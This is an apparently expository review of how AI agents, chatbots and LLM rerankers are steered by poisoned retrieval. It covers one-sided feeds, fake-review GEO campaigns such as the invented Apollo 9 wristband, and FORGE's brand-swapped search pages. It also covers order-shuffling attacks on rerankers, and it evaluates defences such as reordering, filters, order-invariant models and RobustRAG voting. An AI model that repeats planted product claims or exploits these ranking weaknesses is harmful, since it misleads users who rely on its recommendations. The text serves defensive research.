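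The answer a model gives with no evidence is easy to measure, and it shows what the model would do if nobody could influence its reading. Its drawback as a target for a defence is that the most reliable way to restore it is to delete the feed, which makes retrieval pointless.

Yang and colleagues instead aim for a neutral answer, and count a defence as successful when the average stance score moves closer to zero. This suits the disputed questions they chose better than it would suit questions with a clear answer. Because the score is averaged over many questions, ten strongly favourable answers and ten equally unfavourable ones would also give zero. The separate ratings of how well each answer covered the arguments are therefore necessary.

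A better target is the answer the agent would have given after a fair selection. For the vacuum cleaner, a tester could give the agent many random draws of five from the ten reviews and record how often it recommends buying. If nine of the ten customers were unhappy, most draws would be negative, and so would the target. Usman's pool was built with equal support for each side, so a balanced dossier was also a fair sample. On this view, the shift of 0.117 to 0.483 points measures the effect of fair reading on the models and does not count against balancing.

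The shift may still be bad. Some of it could be a sensible response to new arguments, and some could come from the mere presence of text about work, as happened with the neutral Reddit passages. Measuring how far the answers moved from the starting point can't separate these two causes. Where a task has a correct answer, Zheng and colleagues recommend judging a safeguard by whether it improves decisions both with and without the extra material. If the original answers were wrong, a good safeguard might then produce different ones.

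On questions with no correct answer, the paired contrast is a useful test that needs no baseline, because a defended agent should give much the same answer whichever side the attacker favours. The contrast can also be calculated from Yang and colleagues' results for four further models, by subtracting the average score under opposing planted documents from the average under supporting ones. Their scale runs from −1 to +1, so it also spans two points.

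| Model | Gap without a defence | Gap with balancing and an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.413 | 0.026 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.788 | 0.058 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | 0.809 | 0.015 |

The defence removed about 88% of the gap for DeepSeek and more for the others. These models are much larger than Llama 3.2-3B, and the questions covered 42 issues, so the effect of composition is not confined to Usman's setting. A small gap is not enough to show that a defence works, because a saturated model also has one, as does an agent that always answers "it depends". With a defence in place, the agent's answer should also change when the balance of the honest evidence changes, which neither study tested.

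### The Codex agents

Usman ran a separate study on three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each using a different GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as fast and affordable. The agents went through the same five-document audit and 45-document test.

No effect of the 45 documents was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because about one of 18 tests with a 5% error rate would be expected to look significant by chance, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. The table gives the average contrast over the six decisions, then the contrast for the decision about performance with its 95% interval.

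| Model | Five documents, average | 45 documents, average | 45 documents, performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.40 (−0.60 to −0.20) |
| Terra | −0.46 | −0.04 | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) |
| Luna | −0.68 | −0.17 | −0.40 (−0.65 to −0.15) |

Usman rightly does not treat this as proof that the agents are robust. On the performance decision, Sol and Luna both moved by 0.40 points in the direction of the evidence. Neither interval included zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.149 and 0.365. A larger experiment might confirm these effects or find none. The audit also ranked the 18 combinations of model and decision almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.951, which would be surprising if the small effects were only noise.

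The effects of the five documents are harder to dismiss. On work policy, five documents moved Luna by 0.65 points, nearly as far as the matched posts had moved Llama 3.2-3B, but 45 documents moved it by only 0.05. The audit got the order of the effects right but their size badly wrong. As a forecast, the five-document contrast was off by about 0.39 points on average, while a forecast of no effect would have been off by about 0.09. With the open-weight models, the audit had been far more accurate than a forecast of no effect, so its accuracy in one group of models did not carry over to another.

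It is unclear why more one-sided evidence would have less effect. Forty-five posts with the same opinion may have made the selection obvious, or the five documents in the audit may have been more persuasive. Many retrieval systems pass on about five passages, so a developer who looked only at the result for 45 posts would miss the condition closer to ordinary use.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, single passages had a large effect on Sol and steered Luna in both directions. Luna chose the less cautious action 36 percentage points less often after an account of failures and 36 points more often after an account of reliable performance. These results show that the underlying models can be steered in some conditions. They don't contradict Usman's results, because the researchers used other tasks and called the models directly, without Codex and with reasoning switched off.

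Extended reasoning might explain the difference, but the evidence for that is poor. Zheng and colleagues compared the two modes in only one model, Qwen3-32B, and reasoning increased the effect of the favourable account by 23.54 points. The model sometimes wrote that the passage was weak evidence but still used it to justify its choice.

### Limits, and a claim withdrawn

Usman's October results all come from synthetic posts about one domain, remote work. Real posts contain jokes, personal grudges, irrelevant detail and arguments that support neither side clearly, so a selector might find it harder to build a consistent case from them, though it might also find more persuasive material. The matched pool was a good choice for isolating the effect of composition, but it cannot show how often a real ranking program produces feeds as one-sided as those in the experiment.

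The agents also had to choose from a fixed list of options. They could not reply that all the posts took the same side, ask for other sources or postpone the decision, which would often be the best response to a suspicious feed. A forced choice makes decisions easy to score, but it may exaggerate the harm when an agent would otherwise have asked a question. It may also hide harm when an agent keeps the same recommendation but becomes more confident in it or gives worse reasons.

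Usman kept good records of changes to the plan. The released files include an incomplete run with the original answer format and an amendment that introduced a structured one. After the matched-control runs had finished, Usman corrected a fault in how the analysis program filtered topics, and documented the correction. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, but the change of format deserves attention, given how sensitive the June results were to the format of the final question.

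The revision withdrew the June claim that a feed can steer a model only against its default. Usman had based the claim on eight combinations of model and task, in which every significant shift went against a "movable" default. But the experiment had no independent measure of movability. A default counted as movable only if the model changed its answer, so hardly any result could have contradicted the claim. A developer who finds that a model usually gives the same recommendation still has to test whether a one-sided feed can change it.

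## Moving more credible web pages to the top

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed how cheaply sellers can plant fake reviews for AI assistants to read. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that one chatbot recommended the Apollo 9 to people who asked for a smart wristband. An industry insider had invented the product, which supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors", for CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme, then used commercial software to write and post fake reviews of it. According to the China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several platforms were doing so three days later. Three months of such a service cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765).

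People in the trade call it generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems will find and repeat it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. The broadcast showed that dishonest GEO can work, but not how often it fails. Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a test on the live web in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of the researchers' posts about it, but most of the other topics the researchers tried were not picked up.

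False pages about an invented concept have no honest pages to compete with. The same was true of a false article that Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, in which a journalist ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. There are thousands of honest pages about vacuum cleaners, so a seller promoting one has to displace some of them.

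After the broadcast, the vice-president of a Chinese trade association proposed a white list of trusted sources. A milder approach keeps every page but puts those from more credible sites first. Luo and Chen tested this reordering in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) with FORGE, a benchmark that measures how often models recommend products that do not exist.

### Real search results with the brand changed

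Luo and Chen chose 225 real products and services in 15 categories, ranging from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. They searched the web for each one, mostly in Chinese, and saved the first ten usable pages. On the pages they altered, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, so praise for a real phone became praise for a "Lange phone". Each altered page kept its address, search rank and remaining text. They then gave twelve models the ten pages and asked each model for recommendations, usually five.

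This design makes the altered pages hard to recognise by style because real people wrote nearly every word of them. FORGE also starts with the fake brand already among the ten search results. It therefore leaves out the attacker's hardest task, getting the brand into those results, and doesn't estimate how often a seller could succeed.

Luo and Chen measure attack success by the "fooled rate", the share of all model-product pairs in which the final answer contains the invented brand. With the top three pages altered, the rate averaged 42.7% and ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, a small open-weight model from Mistral. The invented brand was the top recommendation in 57% of the answers that contained it. With unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained an invented brand.

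The average rate was 81.7% for restaurants but 22.8% for phones and computers. Models resisted better in categories where they tended to name the same brands as one another when given no pages to read (correlation −0.65). A model that knows the main phone makers can compare an unfamiliar name with them. Few models know the restaurants of Shenzhen well, and questions about such unfamiliar subjects are also the ones for which people most need a search.

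Asking the model for its reasons offers little protection. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a fictitious brand of screen protector and added that technical communities often recommended it, a claim that appeared on none of the altered pages.

A determined seller could also do more than change a name. On 75 of the products, Luo and Chen replaced the top three pages with entirely synthetic reviews, and the average fooled rate rose from 38% to 78%. When they instead kept the real brands on the page and added a promotional paragraph, the rate was 25%. They tested their defences only against the name change, so the results below may overstate how well they all work.

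### The weight of the first page

Luo and Chen varied the number of altered pages for six open-weight models and 45 digital products. They altered pages from the top of the list down, so when two pages were altered, they were the ones at ranks 1 and 2.

| Altered pages | Average fooled rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
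| 5 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 61% | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% | 100% |

They also altered one page at a time at each rank. Altering the page at rank 1 produced the 27% in the table for the two most vulnerable models. The average over all six models was 13% at rank 1 and between 1% and 4% at ranks 2 to 10, so the first page had roughly three to thirteen times the effect of a lower one. Some models also responded to lower pages. GLM-4.6V-Flash, another small open-weight model, recommended the invented brand for 13% of products when only the third page named it.

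In all six models, altering the top three pages together had more effect than the sum of altering each one alone. The average rates were 13%, 2% and 4% when only the page at rank 1, 2 or 3 was altered, which add up to about 20%, and 36% when all three were altered. This may be partly because each change also removes a real competitor from a page. Agreement between the pages probably matters too, and reordering doesn't remove that agreement because all three pages stay in the list.

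In other experiments, the effect of being listed first varied widely. Order had no detectable effect on Llama in Usman's feed study. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured an average advantage of only 2 to 4 percentage points for the first of five hotels, but about 26 points in one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), three frontier models chose almost evenly between identical businesses at different positions in the search results, but strongly favoured whichever sent an offer first. So a developer can't assume that a given model has the first-rank effect that FORGE found. If a model does have it, an instruction is unlikely to remove it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) told shopping agents not to be influenced by a product's position, and the effect remained.

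Rank 1 is also the position an outsider can most easily reach. Luo and Chen sorted the saved pages by who controls what appears on them. Anyone with an account can write on a forum, a question-and-answer site or a blog platform, and such user-written pages made up 52.4% of the results at rank 1, 25.3% at rank 2, 23.6% at rank 3 and 18.7% lower down. The true figures may be higher, because Luo and Chen treated unclassified sites as commercial. A new post may not reach rank 1, but a seller may only need to reply to a thread that is already there.

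### Editorial first, user-written last

The defence reorders the ten pages without changing or removing any. A program looks up each page's web domain in a table that Luo and Chen compiled by hand. The table lists 19 domains as editorial, 13 as commercial and 31 as user-written. Editorial sites include staffed news media and manufacturers' official sites. Commercial sites are shops and marketplaces where sellers fill in a fixed product form. Any domain not in the table counts as commercial.

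The program puts editorial pages first, then commercial ones, then user-written ones. Within each class, the pages keep the search engine's order. The model then receives the reordered list with the same request as before.

Suppose the agent looking for a vacuum cleaner receives these ten invented results, and the top three name a fake brand.

| Search rank | Page | Class | Names the fake brand | New place |
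|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum thread | User-written | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | Review site missing from the table | Commercial | Yes | 4 |
| 3 | Newspaper test | Editorial | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Shop listing | Commercial | No | 5 |
| 5 | Personal blog | User-written | No | 9 |
| 6 | Consumer magazine | Editorial | No | 2 |
| 7 | Manufacturer's site | Editorial | No | 3 |
| 8 | Marketplace listing | Commercial | No | 6 |
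| 9 | Question-and-answer site | User-written | No | 10 |
| 10 | Retailer's catalogue | Commercial | No | 7 |

The forum thread falls from first place to eighth, as intended. But the altered newspaper test rises to first, and the unknown review site drops only to fourth.

Luo and Chen ran the six open-weight models on all 225 products, once with the web pages in their original order and once in the new order, which gives 1,350 pairs of answers. The fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% with the new order, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁹).

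All six models improved. The rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in Ministral-3R, 11.6 in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9.8 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. These three were the most vulnerable models and the only ones whose individual results were statistically significant. The overall result implies an average fall of about 4 points for the three Qwen models. The models that improved most still recommended the fake brand for 38% to 59% of products.

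After reordering, the fake brand disappeared from the answer in 219 pairs, which removed about 32% of the fake recommendations, but it appeared in 106 pairs where it had been absent. The net reduction in fake recommendations was therefore 17%.

### Which altered pages stay near the top

The appendix to Luo and Chen's paper offers an explanation for why reordering led to new fake recommendations even though it adds no fake pages. The rule moves pages down only if their domain is on the user-written list, but the benchmark altered the top three pages whatever their class. The class shares at ranks 1 to 3 imply that about 34% of the altered pages were user-written, 44% commercial or unclassified, and 22% editorial, so the rule could penalise only about a third of the pages it was meant to counter.

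The reordering helped altered editorial pages. Pages within a class stay in search order, and the altered pages came from the top three ranks, so each stayed ahead of every unaltered page in its class. Whenever the top three included an editorial page, an altered page therefore took first place in the new list. Based on the published shares, this happened for between 26% and 66% of products, or about 53% if the classes at the three ranks were independent. A random shuffle would put an altered page first 30% of the time.

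Luo and Chen measured the class shares and the changed answers, but they did not report where the altered pages ended up or split the 325 changed answers by class. The link between promoted pages and new fake recommendations is therefore an inference, though it fits the first-rank effect well. Some answers may have changed only because the prompt was different, as Bounite and Iklassov found when they reordered an agent's tools. Running the same models on randomly shuffled pages would show how much of the improvement came from credibility and how much from moving the altered pages out of the top three places.

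The benchmark probably underestimates the rule in one respect, because a seller can post on a forum but can't usually rewrite a newspaper's vacuum cleaner test. Against an attack confined to forums, the rule would move every fake page down, but only if the attacker didn't adapt. The rule treats an unknown domain as commercial, so a seller could register a new website and have it placed above every forum thread, provided the search engine returned it in the top ten. Luo and Chen's table covered 75% of the sites in the top three results and 63% of those in the top ten, so one more unknown site wouldn't stand out. Moving unknown sites to the bottom would close this gap, but it would also demote every small honest site that nobody had classified.

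The rule discards no pages, but it may still change recommendations drawn from unaltered ones, and Luo and Chen did not test whether it makes those recommendations better or worse. If the first page has the most influence, the rule shifts influence away from honest customers and partly to manufacturers, whose official sites count as editorial. That may be sensible when a user asks about a phone's battery capacity, but harmful when the user asks whether the battery still works after a year.

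A smaller experiment with a gentler rule had a similar result. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a credibility weight:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here s is the type of source, and λ is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45, slightly less than the 0.475 for a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.50. The rule reranks the 15 most similar documents and passes the best five to the model, so unlike Luo and Chen's rule, it can exclude a bad document entirely.

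They tested it on ten health questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but misleading documents still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16. The number of misleading documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This was an easy test, because all ten misleading documents had accurate labels with low weights, such as "AI-generated". Documents with false labels were harder to suppress. Luo and Chen's rule is safer in this respect because it uses the web domain, which a forum user cannot change.

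### A warning and two filters

Luo and Chen compared reordering with three defences that leave the pages unchanged. One adds a warning to the prompt, and the other two remove brands from the finished answer. The table gives the share of fake recommendations each defence removed and the share of real brands it removed from the same answers. The figures for reordering and the prior-knowledge filter cover the six open-weight models, and the rest cover all twelve models.

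| Defence | Fake recommendations removed | Real recommendations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 17%, net | None directly |
| Scepticism prompt | None: the fooled rate rose by 10.5 points | Not measured |
| Prior-knowledge filter | 95% | 68% |
| Agreement filter, four of ten pages | 90% | 63% |

The scepticism prompt instructed the models to distrust unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. In the six open-weight models, the fooled rate fell by an average of 3 percentage points. In the six closed models, it rose by an average of 24, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro it went from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have ignored. The wording may also have helped the attacker, because a brand that appears on three separate websites seems to have the support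 that the prompt requires.

The rise of 10.5 points may include some successful refusals, because the fooled rate counts every answer that contains the invented name, even one that says the model left the brand out because it could not confirm the reviews. Luo and Chen looked for such answers in the main experiment and found almost none, since 99% of the answers they counted had the brand in the list of recommendations. But those answers were written without the scepticism prompt, and a model told to exclude doubtful brands has much more reason to mention one it has excluded. The experiment does not support using the prompt, but the evidence that the prompt does harm is weaker than the rise suggests.

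With the prior-knowledge filter, the model first gives five recommendations without seeing any pages. After the model has read the pages and answered, the filter keeps only the brands that were also on the earlier list. Invented brands are almost never on that list, so the filter removes nearly all of them. It also removes between 62% and 79% of the real brands, depending on the model, including any that the model learned about from the search. The final answer contains only brands that the model would have recommended without searching, so it would exclude a real company that launched last month.

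The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages. The fake brand was on three, so four was the lowest threshold that would remove it. Luo and Chen also tried thresholds of three and five.

| Pages required | Fake brands caught | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

With a threshold of three, the filter helped the attacker. It let through 98% of the fake recommendations and removed about half of the real ones. Honest pages tend to favour different products. In a typical list of ten pages, the most prominent brands included seven to nine different names, depending on the category. A seller who plants the same name on three pages therefore creates more agreement than many real brands have.

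An attacker who controls four pages would get past the threshold of four, just as three pages got past a threshold of three. Luo and Chen did not test four pages against that threshold, but the result follows from the rule. The defender could then require five pages, but that would remove 74% of the real brands, and the attacker could add a fifth page. Adding pages also makes the attack stronger before any filter acts on the answer. In the test on digital products, the average fooled rate was 36% with three altered pages and 50% with five.

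## Removing the effect of item order in recommenders

Luo and Chen's rule moves credible pages to the top because some models give extra weight to the first page. Another kind of defence removes that extra weight, so that a seller gains nothing from a better place in the list. Researchers have developed it mainly for recommenders in which a language model sorts a shortlist of products or films for a particular user. This model is called a reranker because an earlier program has already chosen the candidates.

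Suppose a reranker receives 25 vacuum cleaners and a shopper's past purchases. The vacuum cleaners have no inherent order, but the prompt has to list them in some order. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, identify two ways this arbitrary order affects the scores. Language models usually process text from left to right, so the score of the tenth vacuum cleaner can depend on the nine before it but not on the 15 after it. The model also encodes the distance between words, so a product's score can depend on how far it is from the shopper's history, and products near the end of the list are further away than those near the start.

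### Fifty tries at a better rank

*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) treats the effect of item order as an exploitable weakness. The attacker uses a reranking service that accepts a client's list in any order. The attacker cannot alter the items or the model, but can submit the same 25 items in up to 50 random orders and keep the order that ranks a chosen target highest.

They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on film ratings from MovieLens and on Amazon reviews of books and fashion. For each model and domain, they attacked 300 lists, each with one target. Each target was an item with no later rating from the user in the data.

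Their measure, promo@k, is the share of all targets that rank outside the top k on average over the 50 orderings but inside it in at least one. For example, a target vacuum cleaner that comes ninth on average and fourth in its best ordering counts towards promo@5. A product that averages third does not count, even if one ordering puts it first, because its average rank is already in the top five. A product that averages 15th and reaches seventh at best does not count either, because it never enters the top five.

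For Llama 3.2-3B on MovieLens, promo@5 was 0.12, or 36 of the 300 targets. The table gives results for five Qwen3 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model size | MovieLens | Amazon Fashion | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.353 | 0.497 |
| 1.7 | 0.100 | 0.227 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.387 | 0.497 |
| 8 | 0.097 | 0.317 | 0.570 |
| 14 | 0.140 | 0.273 | 0.477 |

The 0.57 for the 8-billion model on books is the highest figure for any of the eight models. Vulnerability does not fall steadily with model size, and it depends far more on the domain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on position in the Amazon data because it contains less information about each item, but they did not test this. Even larger models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025), Llama 3.3 with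 70 billion parameters ranked films less consistently as the list grew from 10 to 30.

The first random ordering was enough to bring seven of Llama's 300 MovieLens targets into the top five, and five orderings brought in 20. An item that averages sixth place needs only slight luck to get there, but promo@5 counts it the same as one that jumps from 20th to first. Llama tended to rank items higher when they were placed a little after the start of the list, and its average ranking of a target differed by about three places between the best and worst input positions. Random search is a crude attack, and an attacker who learned this pattern could probably promote more targets.

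The assumption about access is harder to accept. A client who can choose the order of the list can often choose its items too, and leaving out a few strong competitors would be simpler than trying 50 orderings. The service could also block this attack by sorting every list by catalogue number before the model reads it, since all 50 submissions would then produce the same result. But some products would then have a permanent advantage because of their catalogue numbers. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that a fixed order only selects one of the order-dependent results.

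### The defences and their cost

The main comparison uses Llama 3.2-3B on MovieLens. It measures ranking quality with nDCG@10, which scores the first ten places of a ranking from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. The last column shows how many times the model must run to rank one list.

| Defence | promo@5 | nDCG@10 | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.829 | 1 |
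| Training on shuffled lists | 0.117 | 0.849 | 1 |
| Penalty for inconsistent scores | 0.007 | 0.777 | 1 |
| Order-invariant architecture | 0.000 | 0.784 | 1 |
| Scoring each item alone | 0.000 | 0.763 | 25 |
| Averaging over 20 orders | about 0 (inferred) | 0.848 | 20 |

Training on shuffled lists protected one target in 300. It improved the rankings a little, but the training never compares the model's answers to two orders of the same list, so the model can rank well on average and still give different answers when the order changes. Shuffling may also have had little to correct, because the ordinary training data already put the relevant items in random positions.

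Relevant passages are often near the front in search data, and a model can learn to expect them there. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, tested RankZephyr, a reranker whose training included random shuffles. When they shuffled the input, its average nDCG@10 over ten search collections still fell from 51.1 to 49.8 on a scale of 100. Part of that fall may be due to the loss of useful information, since a search engine's order is partly a guide to relevance. The MovieLens test doesn't measure what is lost by ignoring order, because its input order held no information about relevance.

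The consistency penalty makes the comparison that shuffling lacks. During training, the model scores the same list in two orders, and a standard formula converts each set of scores into shares that add up to one. If item i has share pᵢ in the first order and qᵢ in the second, then

penalty = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose three vacuum cleaners get shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when listed in one order, and the first two swap shares in the other. The penalty is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.10. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual ranking error. Without the ranking error, a model could avoid the penalty by giving every item the same score.

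The penalty reduced the number of promoted targets from 36 to two, but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.052. On books, it reduced promo@5 from 0.480 to 0.067 and nDCG@10 from 0.618 to 0.552. The loss of quality may depend on training details, because Frohmann and colleagues used a similar penalty on models that score search passages and ranking quality stayed about the same.

The order-invariant architecture, which Bito and colleagues call InvariRank, removes both ways item order can affect the scores. A mask stops the model from using one candidate's text when it processes another's. Every candidate also gets the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the user's history. Both changes are necessary. Zhang and colleagues measured a promo@5 of 0.070 with the mask alone and 0.090 with the shared positions alone.

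With both changes, promo@5 was zero on films and books and 0.003 on fashion, which is one target in 300. Rounding errors may explain the fashion result. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, proved that a similar design is invariant to input order, but found that reordering the input also reorders the arithmetic, and small rounding errors can build up. They saw no inconsistencies when they ran their models at higher numerical precision.

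InvariRank reduced nDCG@10 by 0.045 on films, 0.025 on fashion and 0.108 on books. Its designers acknowledge that the model can no longer compare candidates with one another, which may lose useful information. Other invariant designs have lost less performance. In *Set-LLM*, the invariant models beat the ordinary ones in 18 of 20 comparisons on multiple-choice questions with the options in random order. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) found no loss of average accuracy when they trained a model to choose between options that it processed separately. *Set-LLM* may lose less than InvariRank because the words of its answer can draw on all the options together, whereas InvariRank has no such stage.

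Scoring each item in a separate prompt makes order irrelevant because there is no list. This method had the lowest ranking quality in the table and needs one run per item. It still let 15.7% of the targets reach the top five, because the model misjudged them on their content. Without a defence, 27.3% reached the top five in at least one ordering, including 15.3% that were there on average. Removing the effect of order therefore eliminated the promotions that depended on it, but left roughly the same share of unwanted items in the top five.

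Averaging goes back to *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which had a model rank the same list in 20 random orders and then chose the ranking that disagreed least with all 20 results. This raised GPT-4's score for sorting arithmetic expressions from 83.5 to 89.6, and five orders gave about two thirds of the average gain. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores instead, and nDCG@10 rose from 0.829 to 0.848. They did not attack the averaged model, but inferred the promo@5 of about zero in their appendix from how its scores behaved. This is plausible if the service draws the random orders itself, because the client's order then has no influence. An attacker could still resubmit the list in the hope of a more favourable draw.

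Asking the model to ignore the order had no useful effect. Five differently worded instructions left promo@5 between 0.120 and 0.130. The test put prompting at a disadvantage, however, because the program read the scores directly from the model's word probabilities. The model therefore couldn't write out any reasoning, even when one instruction told it to reason step by step.

### Measuring stability without an attack

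A developer can look for the weakness without choosing targets or searching for good orderings. The test is to shuffle a list several times, rank it each time and compare the rankings. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. A list of 25 items has 300 pairs, so Llama's average of 0.845 on MovieLens means that about 23 pairs changed order between two shuffles. On books, its average was 0.563, or about 66 pairs. With the order-invariant architecture, about one pair changed order on each dataset.

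Across the 24 combinations of model and domain, lower stability went with higher promo@5 (correlation −0.974). Much of this correlation comes from the difference between films and the Amazon products. Adjusting for domain weakened it to −0.776, and among the eight models on MovieLens it was −0.541, which could be due to chance. Some correlation is almost inevitable because the attack consists of shuffling, and an unstable model gives the attacker a wider range of ranks to choose from. Tau is therefore a sensible way to compare models, but the correlation is not independent evidence about the cause of the vulnerability.

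Tau is less reliable for individual lists. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) measured how much two models' rankings changed between two orderings of a list, then used this to predict how much they would vary over four new orderings. The correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.281. They rose to 0.600–0.718 when the four orderings included the original two, largely because the same measurements then appeared on both sides. Comparing two shuffles of a vacuum cleaner list is therefore a poor way to judge whether that list is safe. Du notes that predicting attacks is a different task, so this does not contradict the result for whole models.

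Other common measures can miss the problem. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), one correction method gave items at every input position a similar chance of reaching the top five, as random selection would, yet tau between shuffles stayed below 0.13. Measures of ranking quality can miss it too. Frohmann and colleagues compared five trained models whose nDCG@10 differed by no more than 0.010. When they shuffled the candidates and kept those above a fixed score, the overlap between the sets kept ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the models.

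### One answer for every arrangement

Perfect order invariance would not stop a manipulator from showing the agent in the opening example five favourable reviews. Each of the 252 possible selections of five reviews can be arranged in 120 ways, so a manipulator who controls both selection and order can produce 30,240 different feeds. An order-invariant model gives the same answer to all 120 arrangements of a selection, which reduces the manipulator's options to 252, including the set of five favourable reviews.

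Averaging has the same limit, because averaging 20 answers to the same one-sided set only makes the answer more stable. InvariRank can help even less, since it scores each item without reference to the others and so cannot detect that they all agree. All these defences act only on order, which affected Llama far less than the set's composition did in Usman's matched experiment.

### From a rank to an agent's decision

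Promo@5 measures where an item ends up in a list. An agent may ignore the list, read only the first item or compare all five, so it will not necessarily buy a promoted item.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how the order of search results affected agents' final answers. They gave ten models invented questions and a first page of three search results, in which one document supported the right answer and another a wrong one. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one made nine of the models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the agents received all the evidence in full, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect of order. The two tests differed in other ways, including how much evidence the agents received, so the comparison is rough.

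Order can influence which documents an agent chooses to read. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document. An order-invariant reranker would not remove the effect of order on what an agent reads, because its output is still an ordered list, and an agent that opens only the first few results will still miss the evidence further down.

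## Reading passages separately and combining the answers

Separate reading and voting limits the damage a planted passage can do, because the passage corrupts only the answer drawn from it.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG, a defence of this kind which they describe as the first with a formal guarantee against planted passages. It divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbours in the ranking, and the model answers the question once per group. If an attacker has planted k′ passages, at most k′ of these answers are corrupt. With ten retrieved passages, a single planted one corrupts one of ten answers when each group has one passage, but one of two when each group has five, which leaves no majority of uncorrupted answers. Larger groups give the model more material for each answer, so increasing ω trades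 protection for accuracy on clean passages.

### From ten answers to one

Votes are easy to count when the model picks from a list of options. With free text, a program that compares wording would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different votes, even though they give the same answer. Xiang and colleagues count keywords instead.

1. The model answers from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Call the number of real answers n.
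2. A program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, mainly names, nouns, adjectives and numbers. It counts how many answers contain each one. A passage that repeats "Fuji" 50 times therefore adds only one to the count.
3. The program keeps every keyword whose count reaches the threshold μ = min(αn, β).
4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order and without any passages, and writes the final answer.

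For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. Suppose nine honest passages out of ten lead to "Everest" and one planted passage leads to "Fuji". The threshold is 2, so "Fuji" drops out. If only three of the honest passages are relevant and the other six lead to "I don't know", only four passages produce answers. The threshold then falls to 0.8, both names survive, and the model has to choose between them without any evidence. At these settings, the filter removes a lone planted answer only if at least five honest passages also produce answers. If two planted passages agree, their keyword always survives, because the threshold can't exceed 2 when there are ten passages. Higher settings remove more planted keywords but also more honest ones.

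Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a paragraph, so a variant for longer texts adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each group of passages separately. No probability is greater than one, so a planted passage can add at most one to any word's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the program uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

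### What the certificate covers

A defence may withstand every attack its designers tried and still fail against a better one. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each test question, every final answer that RobustRAG could give if an attacker added k′ passages with any content. The attacker may know the whole system. A question counts as certified if all these answers are correct.

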